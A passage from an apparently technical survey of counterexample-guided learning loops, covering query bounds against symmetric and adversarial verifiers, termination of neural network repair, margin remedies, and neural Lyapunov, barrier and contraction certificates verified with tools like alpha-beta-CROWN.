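$$\text{CE}(h, c \mid \text{history}) = \text{CE}(c, h \mid \text{history})$$

Here $h$ is the proposal, $c$ is the target, the history consists of earlier proposals, and CE is the probability distribution over the counterexamples that the source may return. A source that returns the first disagreement in a fixed order is symmetric, as was the verifier in the division example, which tried the inputs from 0 to 15 in turn. The hostile verifier for one-member sets isn't symmetric, because it returns $a$ when the learner proposes $\{a\}$ and the target is $\{b\}$, but $b$ when the proposal and target are swapped.

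For a finite class of Littlestone dimension $d$, Braverman and colleagues prove that a learner needs at most $2d+1$ proposals on average against any symmetric source. The proof treats each round as a game in which an opponent chooses the target, and the learner loses the round if the dimension stays the same. If the learner knew the opponent's probabilities for choosing each target, it could use them to choose its proposals. Proposal and target would then be interchangeable, and since at most one of them can give the answer that preserves the dimension, the learner would lose at most half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some random strategy does equally well without knowing the opponent's probabilities.

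The bound has the right order of magnitude for every finite class, because each class has a symmetric source that forces at least $d/2$ proposals on average. The bound also holds if the target changes between rounds, as long as each new target agrees with all the earlier corrections. But the learner has to know how the source generates counterexamples, calculate Littlestone dimensions, and solve a game over all the remaining candidates, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

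### Infinite classes

With infinitely many candidates, the guarantee can fail even for one-member sets, whose Littlestone dimension is still 1. Suppose the verifier returns the smallest counterexample. If the possible members are 1 to $n$, the learner can propose $\{n\}$, and the verifier will return any smaller target as the counterexample. If any whole number is possible, the learner has no largest number to propose. When it guesses below the target, the verifier returns the guess, and the learner finds out only that the target is larger. To finish, it has to guess the target or a number above it, without knowing how large the target is.

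A learner that doubles its guess each time eventually finds the target. For a target of one million, its 21st guess is 1,048,576, the verifier returns 1,000,000, and the next proposal is right. But larger targets take longer, and no limit on the average number of proposals holds for all of them. Random counterexamples have the same problem if large numbers are rare enough. Suppose the verifier draws 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If the learner proposes $\{1\}$ and the target is $\{21\}$, the chance that the counterexample is 21 is about one in a million.

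Chase and colleagues restore a limit by assuming that the target is also random, with known probabilities. The learner starts with a finite set of candidates that probably contains the target, and enlarges the set if it doesn't succeed within a certain number of rounds. The average number of proposals is then roughly proportional to the Littlestone dimension, with some logarithmic factors. Runs for unlikely targets can still be long, which is a weakness if those targets are the ones that matter.

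### When users flag an error without correcting it

People who report a bad answer from a language model often don't supply a good one. When there are only two possible answers, the learner loses no information, because if one is wrong the other must be right. But suppose the learner is choosing among 100 candidates that each give a different answer to a single question. Being told the right answer identifies the right candidate at once, while being told that an answer is wrong rules out only one candidate, so the learner may need 99 such reports.

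For a class with $k$ possible answers to each input, Braverman and colleagues prove that the average number of proposals against a symmetric source grows at most in proportion to $d\,k \log k$. Some classes need that many. The learner doesn't know the right answer to a flagged input, so it can't discard every candidate that disagrees with that answer. Instead, their algorithm keeps a separate hypothesis for every way of labelling the flagged inputs and adjusts the weight of each as more flags arrive.

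If $k$ is the number of possible replies from a language model, the bound is too large to be useful. The comparison is probably too pessimistic, though, because most requests have many acceptable replies, whereas in this theorem each input has a single correct answer. A flag with even a rough category, such as "should have refused", may give the developer most of the information they need.

### Attackers and user reports

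An attacker optimised against the current model need not be symmetric. PGD follows the gradients of the network it attacks. If the network and the correct classifier swapped places, those gradients would change, and PGD would generally find different images. The same applies to a language model trained to break other models, because its prompts depend on how its target responds.

A red team that reports only harmful answers breaks the symmetry in a simpler way. Suppose each candidate model answers just one of $n$ requests, and only request $b$ is harmless. If the model answers some other request $a$, the red team reports $a$ but never reports that the model refused $b$. The hostile verifier behaves the same way, so finding the right model can take $n-1$ rounds. A real network could also refuse everything, which corresponds to proposing the empty set, but that helps only if someone then reports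 the wrongful refusal.

User reports come closer to symmetry if people's requests don't depend on the model and they report both kinds of error equally often. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. People stop asking for things that a model refuses, and some deliberately look for harmful answers. Learning can slow gradually as reports become less symmetric. In the example above, if harmful answers are nine times as likely to be reported as wrongful refusals, each report reveals the right request with probability 1/10, and the average number of wrong proposals rises from about two to at most ten.

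Without symmetry, only the worst-case limits apply, and these can be almost as large as the class itself if the learner may only propose hypotheses from the class. A developer can make the source symmetric by testing every version of a model on the same prompts in the same order, recording both harmful answers and wrongful refusals, and returning the first failure. But acceptance then shows only that the model handles those prompts correctly, and an attacker that adapts to the model can search far beyond them.

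## Repairing models with continuous parameters

A learner that adjusts a continuous parameter can correct a failure with an arbitrarily small change, so it can keep correcting failures forever while making little progress. Boetius and colleagues studied when this happens during model repair. They used robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that stay acceptable whatever value an uncertain quantity takes.

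Here the uncertain quantity is the input. As before, $J(\theta)$ measures how badly the model does its ordinary task, and the output for an input $x$ is acceptable when $f(\text{net}_\theta(x)) \ge 0$. Even one input that ranges over an interval creates infinitely many constraints, but after $N$ counterexamples the learner has to meet only $N$ of them. The learner and then the verifier solve

$$\theta^{(N)} = \arg\min_\theta J(\theta) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; f\big(\text{net}_\theta(x^{(i)})\big) \ge 0 \;\text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, N,$$

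$$x^{(N+1)} = \arg\min_{x \in X} f\big(\text{net}_{\theta^{(N)}}(x)\big).$$

The verifier looks for the *worst violation*, the input with the lowest value of $f$. If that value is at least zero, the loop stops.

If the loop stops, the model it has found is safe, and no other safe model has a lower $J$, because the learner minimised $J$ over all weights that pass on the stored inputs, and every safe model passes on those inputs. If the learner finds only local minima, the result is a local minimum of $J$ among safe models.

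### Linear models and single neurons

Suppose $f(\text{net}_\theta(x))$ is linear in $x$, as in linear regression, and $X$ is a box or another bounded shape with flat sides. A linear function on such a shape reaches its lowest value at a corner, so the verifier can always return a corner as its counterexample. Every new candidate passes the stored corners, so none of them can be a counterexample again. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so the loop needs at most 32 corrections, whatever $J$ is. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the number of corners has 237 digits, so the loop is still certain to stop but may take too long to be useful.

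The argument also works for a single neuron, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a function that never decreases, such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). If one input rises while the others stay fixed, the neuron's output either never falls or never rises. So from any worst violation in a box, we can move along one input at a time, in the direction that doesn't raise $f$, until we reach a side of the box. Doing this for every input leads to a corner where the violation is at least as bad. Boetius and colleagues conclude that the loop stops for single neurons, including linear classifiers, if the verifier returns a corner whenever several points tie for worst.

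### Inputs without limits

If the inputs are unbounded, the loop may never stop. In a one-parameter example from Boetius and colleagues, the network has two outputs, $\max(0, -\theta)$ and $\max(0, \theta - x)$, whose sum must be at least 1 for every real number $x$. The learner minimizes the first output. The requirement holds only when $\theta \leq -1$, so the best correct value is $\theta = -1$.

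But the first output is zero for every $\theta \ge 0$, so the learner starts in that range, say at 0. Every $x \ge 0$ is then an equally bad violation. If the verifier returns 0, the learner can clear it by moving to $\theta = 1$, which keeps the first output at zero. The verifier then returns 1, the learner moves to 2, and so on, away from the correct answer. A gradient-based learner would get stuck even sooner, because a small change in $\theta$ does not reduce these violations.

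If the inputs ran only from 0 to 100, $\theta = 101$ would be correct, and the loop would reach it after at most 101 corrections. Convergence proofs for such loops usually assume bounded sets, and *Adaptive discretization-based algorithms for semi-infinite programs with unbounded variables* confirms that convergence problems can arise when the sets are unbounded.

### Neural networks on bounded inputs

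Most specifications for neural networks have bounded inputs, and Boetius and colleagues could not settle whether the loop terminates in this case. The argument about corners doesn't apply, because the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the weights change. The proof of non-termination doesn't apply either, because the counterexamples can't diverge to infinity.

The general theory of problems with infinitely many constraints gives a weaker guarantee. Blankenship and Falk analysed the same loop in 1976. According to their theorem, as stated in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022), if the candidates start out in a closed and bounded region, the loop either stops at an optimal solution or produces candidates that can accumulate only around optimal solutions. But Turan, Jäschke and Kannan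 point out in *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023) that the loop may not reach a candidate satisfying every constraint in finitely many rounds.

This can happen even with a tiny network. Suppose the output is $|x - \theta| + \theta - 1$, which must be non-negative for every $x$ from 0 to 1. A ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute this function, with $\theta$ as one of its biases. The output is lowest at $x = \theta$, where it equals $\theta - 1$, so the smallest correct $\theta$ is 1. Suppose also that the verifier returns the worst violation, and the learner picks the smallest $\theta \ge 0$ that satisfies the requirement at every counterexample so far. The learner starts at 0, and the verifier returns $x = 0$. The learner then moves to 1/2, and the verifier returns $x = 1/2$. The next candidates are 3/4,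 7/8 and 15/16, and the learner keeps getting closer to 1 without reaching it.

The example doesn't settle the open question, because its learner can change only one bias. Boetius and colleagues ask about a learner that adjusts all the weights together. In this example, such a learner could add 1 to the output and finish after one correction.

Later work also doesn't seem to have settled whether the loop terminates. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) still describes the loop as not generally guaranteed to terminate. *Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization* (Bigi and Tomassini, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner finds a global minimum, which is unrealistic for neural networks. It shows that the loop can still converge to a *stationary point*, where no small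 change brings a first-order improvement, but only in the limit and under further conditions.

### The worst violation or just any violation

Many exact verifiers for neural networks stop at the first violation they find, because finding the worst one takes longer. Boetius and colleagues prove that with such a verifier, the loop may run forever even for a linear model with one parameter. For example, suppose the model's output is $\theta - x$, which must be non-negative for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The learner picks the smallest $\theta$ that works for the counterexamples found so far, while the correct value is 1.

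The learner starts at $\theta = 0$. If the verifier returns the worst violation, $x = 1$, the learner moves to 1 and the loop ends after one correction. But the verifier could also return 1/6, which is a genuine counterexample. The learner then moves to 1/6, the verifier returns 1/4, and the learner moves to 1/4. The verifier continues with 3/10, 1/3 and so on, following the formula

$$x^{(N)} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{N+2}.$$

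Every counterexample is real and the learner corrects each one permanently, but the candidates approach 1/2, an incorrect value. In the example with $|x - \theta|$, the candidates approached a correct value.

The loop's results may not converge to the optimal value when the search for the worst violation is only approximate. *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods* (Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios, 2019) gives a counterexample to an earlier claim that they still converge.

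The worst violation isn't always the most informative one. Turan and colleagues describe a problem with a single parameter between 0 and 6 in which the loop takes 28 rounds to reach the optimum when it uses the worst violation each time, though one well-chosen violation would have been enough. They therefore choose the constraint that raises the learner's best achievable $J$ the most, although finding that constraint can be as hard as solving the original problem.

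### Clearing each counterexample by a margin

A standard remedy is to require the learner to satisfy the condition at each counterexample by a margin $\eta$, while the verifier still checks the original condition. In the example with $\theta - x$, a counterexample $x$ then forces $\theta$ up to at least $x + \eta$. The next counterexample must be larger than $\theta$, so it is more than $\eta$ above the last one. All counterexamples lie between 0 and 1, so about $1/\eta$ rounds are enough, whichever ones the verifier returns.

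With $\eta = 0.1$, the learner responds to the counterexample 1/6 by moving $\theta$ to about 0.27, which also covers 1/4. The verifier can still return 3/10 and then 9/22 from its old sequence, but 9/22 moves $\theta$ to 0.51, past every number in the sequence. The loop needs at most ten corrections, and the final $\theta$ is at most 0.1 larger than necessary. A margin also makes the loop terminate in the example with $|x - \theta|$, after seven corrections if the margin is 0.01. If the verifier required the same margin as the learner, the counterexamples could keep advancing in small steps as before.

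The margin can also rule out correct candidates. If $\theta$ could not exceed 1, the only correct value would be 1, and a counterexample at 0.95 would require 1.05. The learner would then wrongly report that there is no solution.

Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, prove a similar result for any number of parameters. They put the tolerance in the verifier rather than the learner. The learner satisfies the stored constraints exactly, and the verifier accepts any candidate whose worst violation is at most $V$, so the accepted candidate may still violate the specification slightly.

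Their proof assumes that the candidates lie in a ball of radius $R$, and that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes the value of any constraint by at most $Gd$. When the verifier rejects a candidate, that candidate violates some constraint by more than $V$, and all later candidates satisfy that constraint. Any two rejected candidates are therefore more than $V/G$ apart. Balls of radius $V/2G$ around them can't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $R + V/2G$. With $n$ parameters, comparing the volumes gives a limit on the number $K$ of rejected candidates:

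$$K \le \left(\frac{2RG}{V} + 1\right)^{n}.$$

The published formula lacks the factor 2 because the proof treats the diameter of each small ball as its radius. The same argument applies to a learner's margin, with $\eta$ in place of $V$. For $\theta - x$, where $R = 1/2$ and $G = 1$, this argument gives $1/\eta + 1$.

The proof doesn't require convexity, so it also covers neural networks with bounded weights and inputs, as long as the learner can always find weights that clear every stored counterexample by the margin. But the limit grows exponentially with the number of weights. An aircraft-control network in the repair experiments of Boetius and colleagues has 13,305 weights and biases. If each contributed only a factor of 11, as a single parameter does with a margin of 0.1, the limit would have almost 14,000 digits. The factor for a deep network is probably much larger, since a small change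 in the weights can change the output a lot.

Real runs can be far shorter. Mutapcic and Boyd typically needed about ten rounds to get a good solution. In one problem, they chose signal weights for 40 antennas whose exact positions were uncertain, and the loop met a tolerance of 0.0001 after 20 rounds. In a problem with 50 variables, they also tried discarding old constraints, keeping no more than the 250 most violated. The loop still converged, but more slowly and erratically.

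### Repair in practice

For their own experiments, Boetius and colleagues took the learner from Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*. It turns each stored counterexample $x^{(i)}$ into a penalty and minimises

$$J(\theta) + \sum_i \mu_i \max\big(0, -f(\text{net}_\theta(x^{(i)}))\big)$$

by ordinary training. If the network still fails on a counterexample afterwards, the learner doubles its weight $\mu_i$ and trains again. It returns a network only when every stored counterexample passes, so it is a consistent learner whenever it succeeds.

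Boetius and colleagues repaired four kinds of neural network:

- An MNIST digit classifier had to keep the right label for 25 training images when each pixel changed by at most 0.03.
- The ACAS Xu networks advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They must never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow.
- A small network that predicts whether two particles will collide had to resist small changes to groups of ten inputs.
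- In a learned database index, a small network looks at a search key and picks one of several linear models, which then predicts the key's position in a sorted list. The network's choice could be off by at most one model.

The table gives the share of cases in which repair succeeded within the time limit, which was three hours for MNIST and ACAS Xu and one hour for the others.

| Network | Cases | Verifier returns worst violation | Verifier returns first violation found | PGD first, then verifier |
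|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 82.5% | 100% | PGD found almost no counterexamples |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Database index | 50 | 92% | 92% | 94% |

On MNIST and ACAS Xu, repairing with the worst violations usually took fewer rounds, as expected from the theory. But finding them took so long that repair was usually faster with the verifier that stopped at the first violation. On the two smaller kinds of network, the choice rarely changed the repair time by more than 30 seconds. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had earlier found that worse violations led to more successful repairs. They searched with a fast optimiser that could miss violations, so looking for a worse one probably took them less time.

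Falsifiers saved more time, at least on MNIST. PGD found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the verifier, though they were sometimes worse. Running PGD first, and the verifier only when PGD found nothing, was the fastest method in 70% of the MNIST cases. Using the first-violation verifier alone was fastest in 26%. The verifier often found more counterexamples after PGD no longer could, which led to several more rounds.

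The ACAS Xu experiments used SpecRepair's falsifier instead of PGD. The falsifier was about ten times as fast as the verifier, but it sometimes led to more rounds or made the final verification slower, so the overall gain was smaller than expected.

The theory was most directly useful for the linear models in the database index. Each has a single input, so the worst violation of any linear condition lies at one end of an interval. Boetius and colleagues could therefore write down every constraint that mattered and solve the problem by quadratic programming, without a loop. They compared this method with SpecRepair and with Ouroboros, which adds counterexamples to the training data and refits the model. They tested all three on 100 linear models, whose predictions had to be within 100 or 150 positions of the correct one.

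| Method | Success, within 100 positions | Success, within 150 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros, up to 5 rounds | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair, up to 2 rounds | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |

Quadratic programming fails only if no linear model meets the specification by a tiny margin, which was added to avoid rounding errors. It failed on 28% of the cases, so those had no solution under this stricter limit. SpecRepair failed on another 14% that did have a solution, so a failed repair doesn't show that the specification is unrealizable.

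### Why practice was kinder than the worst case

None of the neural-network repairs needed very many rounds, even with the verifier for which Boetius and colleagues had proved that the loop can run forever. The repairs that failed either ran out of time or got stuck because the learner couldn't remove the counterexamples it already had.

One reason may be that the learner had to clear each counterexample by a margin of 0.0001. But in the example with $\theta - x$, that margin alone would still allow 10,000 corrections. A more important reason is probably that nothing makes an ordinary verifier return violations just ahead of the current candidate. If it picked violations at random in that example, the same margin would end the loop after about ten corrections on average. Training also probably overshoots, because it proceeds in steps and doubles the penalty on any counterexample that remains,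 whereas the proof of non-termination assumes a learner that moves exactly as far as it must.

These explanations are still conjectures. Boetius and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why the loop stops in practice with such verifiers. Their tests were also small. They acknowledge that a specification covering 25 images has no practical relevance. They chose this size so they could repeat the repair 50 times with each verifier.

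## Loops that end in a proof: neural certificates and certified training

Engineers who design controllers for drones, robots and power systems run counterexample loops that often end in a proof. The learner proposes a *certificate*, a function of the system's state, and the verifier checks an inequality at each state, so it doesn't have to follow every path the system could take. If the inequality holds at every state, a theorem guarantees how the system behaves from then on. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, uses the term "neural proof" for such a theorem's conditions together with a neural network that meets them.

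Three kinds of certificate are common, and one small system can illustrate them all. Suppose a quantity $x$ changes at the rate $-x + x^3$. It converges to 0 if it starts between −1 and 1, and grows without bound in magnitude if it starts below −1 or above 1.

- A *Lyapunov function* is lowest at the resting point and falls along every path. Here $x^2$ works, because it changes at the rate $-2x^2(1-x^2)$, which is negative everywhere between −1 and 1 except at 0 itself.
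- A *barrier certificate* separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. Suppose the system starts within 0.5 of 0, and states 0.9 or more away are unsafe. The function $x^2 - 0.49$ is negative at every start and positive at every unsafe state. On the border between them, at 0.7 and −0.7, it is falling, so no path can cross.
- A *contraction metric* measures the distance between neighbouring paths in such a way that the distance shrinks at some minimum rate. Between −0.5 and 0.5, ordinary distance works, and the gap between two paths shrinks by at least 22% per unit of time.

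Real systems have several state variables, and a suitable function is hard to guess, so the learner trains a neural network to satisfy the inequality at sampled states. The verifier then has to check the inequality at the states in between. As with ConVer's contracts, rejecting one certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

### How a verifier covers every state

In the loop Abate describes, the verifier is an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to formulas about real numbers. These solvers are slow on neural networks. It is faster to compute a guaranteed lower bound on a function over a whole box of states. If the function must be positive, a positive lower bound proves this for every state in the box at once.

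Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this. It replaces each nonlinear operation with straight lines that lie above and below it, then works backwards through the network to get a single linear bound in terms of the inputs. Suppose it has to prove that

$$F(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x + 0.2$$

is positive for every $x$ from −1 to 1. The ReLU is never below zero, so $F(x)$ is at least $-0.5x + 0.2$. But this bound falls to −0.3 at $x = 1$, so it settles nothing. If the verifier splits the range at 0, the ReLU is itself a straight line on each half, the bounds become exact, and both halves have a minimum of 0.2. Choosing a better line also works. The line $0.5x$ stays below the ReLU too, and gives a lower bound of 0.2 without any splitting.

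α,β-CROWN first runs PGD to look for a violation, then tries the bound on the whole box, and then splits the boxes it could not settle. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. If the verifier runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used α,β-CROWN to verify a controller for a simple oscillator in 4 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal took almost 11 hours. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, a system with four state variables, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

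In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025) use a verifier that splits boxes. It stops when a box becomes smaller than a set size and returns that box's midpoint as a potential counterexample, so it is sound but not complete. They argue that this doesn't harm the overall loop, because the next round can use a smaller limit. But the candidate barrier function may already satisfy the condition at the midpoint, leaving the learner nothing to correct.

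### A grid that proves something

Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, analyses what can go wrong when a verifier rejects valid candidates. The candidate is a matrix $M(x)$ that defines how to measure distance near the state $x$. It is a contraction metric with rate $\lambda$ if the matrix

$$C(x) = \dot{M}(x) + A(x)^{\top} M(x) + M(x)A(x) + 2\lambda M(x)$$

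has no positive eigenvalue at any state. Here $A$ contains the derivatives of the system's equations, and $\dot{M}$ is the rate at which $M$ changes along the system's path. Write $h(x)$ for the largest eigenvalue of $C(x)$. The specification is then $h(x) \le 0$ for every allowed $x$.

The verifier evaluates $h$ only on a grid. Let $\tau$ be the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and let $L$ be a limit on how fast $h$ can change, so that moving a distance $d$ changes it by at most $Ld$. The verifier accepts if

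$$h(x_i) \le -L\tau \quad \text{at every grid point } x_i.$$

Acceptance is correct because any state $x$ has a grid point $x_i$ within $\tau$ of it, so $h(x) \le h(x_i) + L\tau \le 0$. The argument fails if $L$ is only an estimate from samples, so Preciado calculates a proven upper bound on $L$ for each candidate and rounds every calculation in the direction that makes acceptance harder.

This verifier isn't complete either. A valid candidate can have $h$ below zero by less than $L\tau$ at some grid points, and the verifier then returns those points even though they aren't counterexamples.

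The loop must still stop under idealised assumptions. Suppose that $L$ never exceeds some fixed value, and that training requires $h$ to be below zero by at least $\tau$ times that value. Suppose also that some candidate meets this requirement at every point that could enter the training data, and that the learner is consistent, meaning that it always finds a candidate that meets the requirement at every stored point. A stored grid point can then never fail the verifier's test again, so each rejection adds a new grid point to the data. The loop stops after at most as many additions as there are grid points, which is about four million for Preciado's finer grid. His learner, however, takes a fixed number of steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, so it is not guaranteed to be consistent.

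### Valid candidates that the verifier never accepts

The loop can get stuck on a correct candidate when the training condition is weaker than the verifier's. Suppose $L = 10$ and $\tau = 0.01$, so the verifier requires $h \le -0.10$ at every grid point. The training loss at each stored point is $\max(0, h(x) + 0.05)$, which is zero once $h(x) \le -0.05$. Suppose the learner reaches a candidate with $h = -0.06$ at every grid point and no higher value elsewhere.

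This candidate is valid, and its loss is zero. The verifier rejects it because −0.06 is greater than −0.10, and returns some grid points for further training. The loss at those points is also zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. The verifier then rejects the same candidate again, and this repeats for as long as the loop runs. Preciado calls this a stall. It differs from the previous section's examples of endless loops because the counterexamples are false and the weights never change.

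Halving the grid spacing would solve the problem without retraining, because the verifier would then require only −0.05. Preciado's other remedy is to *couple* the margins by always training with a somewhat larger margin than the verifier required in the last round, for example 1.3 times as large. Here that would be −0.13. But retraining also changes $L$, so the verifier may require a larger margin the next time.

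Coupling makes a second failure possible. Every term of $C$ is proportional to $M$, so multiplying the whole metric by 3 also multiplies $h$ and $L$ by 3. The learner can use this to satisfy the training requirement without improving anything:

| Metric multiplied by | $h$ at every grid point | Verifier requires | Next training requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.39 |
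| 9 | −0.54 | −0.90 | −1.17 |

Each new candidate meets the latest training requirement, but the verifier rejects every one, and $L$ grows without limit. Preciado proves that such an infinite sequence exists if the first metric is already valid at every state, the bound on $L$ scales with the metric, and the hypothesis space contains every scaled-up version of that metric. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent would produce this sequence. The metrics in his main experiments have a fixed minimum size built in, so their hypothesis space generally doesn't contain every scaled-up version.

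The remedy is to divide $h$ by the trace of $M$, the sum of its diagonal entries. Scaling the metric multiplies $h$ and the trace by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and the learner has to change the metric's shape instead.

### The remedies in practice

Preciado tested the loop on a system with two state variables, each ranging from −2 to 2. The metrics had nine adjustable parameters. He trained from 20 random starts in each setting, for up to 12 rounds of retraining, and counted a run as diverged if the bound on $L$ grew more than a hundredfold.

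| Grid points | $h$ divided by the trace | Training margin | Certified | Stalled | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 × 121 | yes | fixed | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 121 × 121 | yes | coupled | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | yes | coupled | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | yes | fixed | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | no | coupled | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | no | fixed | 20 | 0 | 0 |

On the coarse grid, coupling replaced the stall with divergence, and the bound on $L$ grew by a factor of up to 9.9 million. The shape of the metrics changed so that the proven bound on $L$ grew faster than the learner could improve $h$. The scaling failure was not the cause, since these runs divided by the trace. Nearly all of the improvement came from the finer grid, where neither remedy increased the number of certified runs and the version with both did slightly worse than the rest. The test of coupling without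 the trace was weak, because the verifier's requirements in those runs were so low that the coupled margin never rose above the fixed one.

The stall also occurred with a different verifier. Preciado used a box-splitting verifier and a fixed training margin on a system with three state variables. The verifier certified 11 of 20 runs. The other nine used up its budget of boxes, then stopped because retraining had zero loss and left the weights unchanged.

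A third experiment raises doubts about how much the counterexamples contribute. Preciado trained small neural metrics for a model of two connected power generators, over three ranges of states. Training with the verifier's counterexamples produced certificates in all 20 runs on the smallest range and in none on the two larger ones. Training with the same loss on a fixed set of random points gave the same counts. He then rechecked every final candidate with eight times as many boxes, without retraining, and two more candidates from the counterexample loop passed on the middle range. Both had already been valid when the loop stopped. No additional candidates trained on the fixed points passed, but two cases are too few to show an advantage for counterexamples.

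None of these successes needed a neural network. A constant matrix chosen by hand certifies the two-variable system, and another certifies the smallest range of the generator model.

### The price of covering every state

The fine grid worked because it reduced the margin that the verifier required, but grids quickly become too large. Suppose each of $n$ state variables ranges from $-B$ to $B$, and a valid candidate has slack $s$, meaning that $h \le -s$ everywhere. Preciado shows that a grid is fine enough to certify it if the number of points along each axis is at least

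$$1 + \frac{B\sqrt{n}\,L}{s}.$$

With $B = 2$, $L = 10$ and $s = 0.1$, two state variables need 284 points per axis, or about 80,000 in total. Six variables need 491 per axis, or about $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ in total. At a billion evaluations per second, a single check would take more than five months, and the loop runs a check every round.

Neural metrics make this worse because their proven bounds on $L$ tend to be larger. For the two-variable system, Preciado's network with six hidden units needed a grid of 64 million points, on which 13 of 20 runs succeeded. Only one of those 13 metrics also passed on the grid of four million points that had been enough for the simpler metrics. Each round took about 1.4 seconds for training and 11 seconds for verification.

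Splitting boxes only where necessary takes much less computation than the grid when most of the region has plenty of slack. On three of the simpler metrics, it needed 47 to 121 boxes and ran 27 to 73 times as fast. But in the worst case, the number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Slack therefore pays off in computing time. In the grid formula, doubling it cuts the number of points by a factor of about 4 with two variables and about 64 with six. It also allows for errors in the model of the system, which matters because the proof is about the model's equations and a real machine never follows them exactly. Preciado proves that a certificate carries over to the real system if

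$$\eta > \mu_1 \delta_0 + 2b\,\delta_1,$$

where $\eta$ is the proven slack, $\delta_0$ limits the error in the equations and $\delta_1$ the error in their derivatives. The other two constants describe the metric: $b$ limits its size and $\mu_1$ how fast it varies. In his example, this guaranteed the result for a disturbance of relative size up to 0.0022, and sampled states showed no violation at four times that size. A learner that only tries to clear its counterexamples has no reason to produce more slack than it must.

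### Training on the verifier's own bounds

*Certified training* gives the learner the verifier's bounds instead of individual counterexamples. α,β-CROWN calculates the bound for a box using ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the bound. The loss for a box is zero once its bound proves the inequality for that box. If the boxes cover all the allowed states, a total loss of zero proves that the inequality holds for every allowed state.

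Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) built a complete method on this idea in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. In every training step, they push whole sets of states through the network and penalise the lowest possible output for the unsafe states and the highest for the starting states. The border between the two sets, where the function is zero, moves whenever the weights change. They therefore split the state space repeatedly, discard every piece that provably contains no zero, and require the function to be falling on the rest. Preciado's stall can't happen here because training and acceptance apply the same test, but training can still get stuck with a loss above zero.

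They compared their method with FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, on 13 test systems with ten random starts each. Their method succeeded in every run, while FOSSIL succeeded in every run on ten of the systems and in 70% to 90% of runs on the other three. FOSSIL always finished in one cycle on four systems with three to nine state variables, but it averaged 17.4 cycles on another system with eight variables, with up to 1,000 passes of training per cycle. On that system, it took 48 seconds, compared with 1 second for certified training.

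However, FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, and on one of them it took 0.1 seconds compared with 19. The perfect success rate also depended on choosing a suitable network for each system. On the system just mentioned, a network with a single linear layer never succeeded within 10,000 passes, no matter how finely Kranzlmüller and colleagues split the state space.

The α,β-CROWN tutorial recommends certified training for similar reasons. According to Li and colleagues, counterexample loops usually need a carefully designed starting point, and the networks they produce can be hard to verify even when they are correct. For a drone model with six state variables, certified training produced a network that could be verified five times as fast. They suggest splitting any box whose bound does not improve, and keeping a loss on counterexamples as an extra safeguard.

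The two-stage method is another way to deal with the starting point. In the first stage, Li and colleagues train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, on states from inside and outside the region from which the controller currently seems to succeed. In the second, they run the counterexample loop, with PGD as the falsifier. On the cart and pole, the loop alone produced nothing usable, because counterexamples piled up faster than training could remove them. After the first stage alone, every simulated path converged, but PGD still found violations. With both stages, all five runs ended in a formal proof.

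Even then, small violations can survive the loop near the edges of the region. The verifier handles them by slightly shrinking the region it certifies, so the learner doesn't have to remove these last few counterexamples. The Lyapunov function has to decrease only at states where its value lies between two limits, $c_1$ and $c_2$. When the verifier finds a violation close to either limit, it moves that limit to exclude the state. The new region lies inside the old one, so its proofs for the boxes it has already checked still hold.

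This method also did better than an earlier form of certified training, which succeeded in one of five runs on the cart and pole and proved a region about 330 times smaller. The methods differ in more than the choice of loop, since the earlier one works in discrete time steps and keeps its training region fixed. But the comparison suggests that choosing training states well can matter as much as training on the verifier's bounds.

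### Proved robustness and tested robustness

As systems get larger, the evidence for these controllers gets weaker. Li and colleagues proved the full Lyapunov condition for systems with two and four state variables. For three systems with six variables, a strong PGD attack found no violation, but they did not prove the full condition. For one of the three, they could prove only that paths never leave a small region, and that proof took 58 hours. With twelve variables, even after a prolonged counterexample loop, longer attacks with more restarts often still found violations, although more than a million simulated paths all converged.

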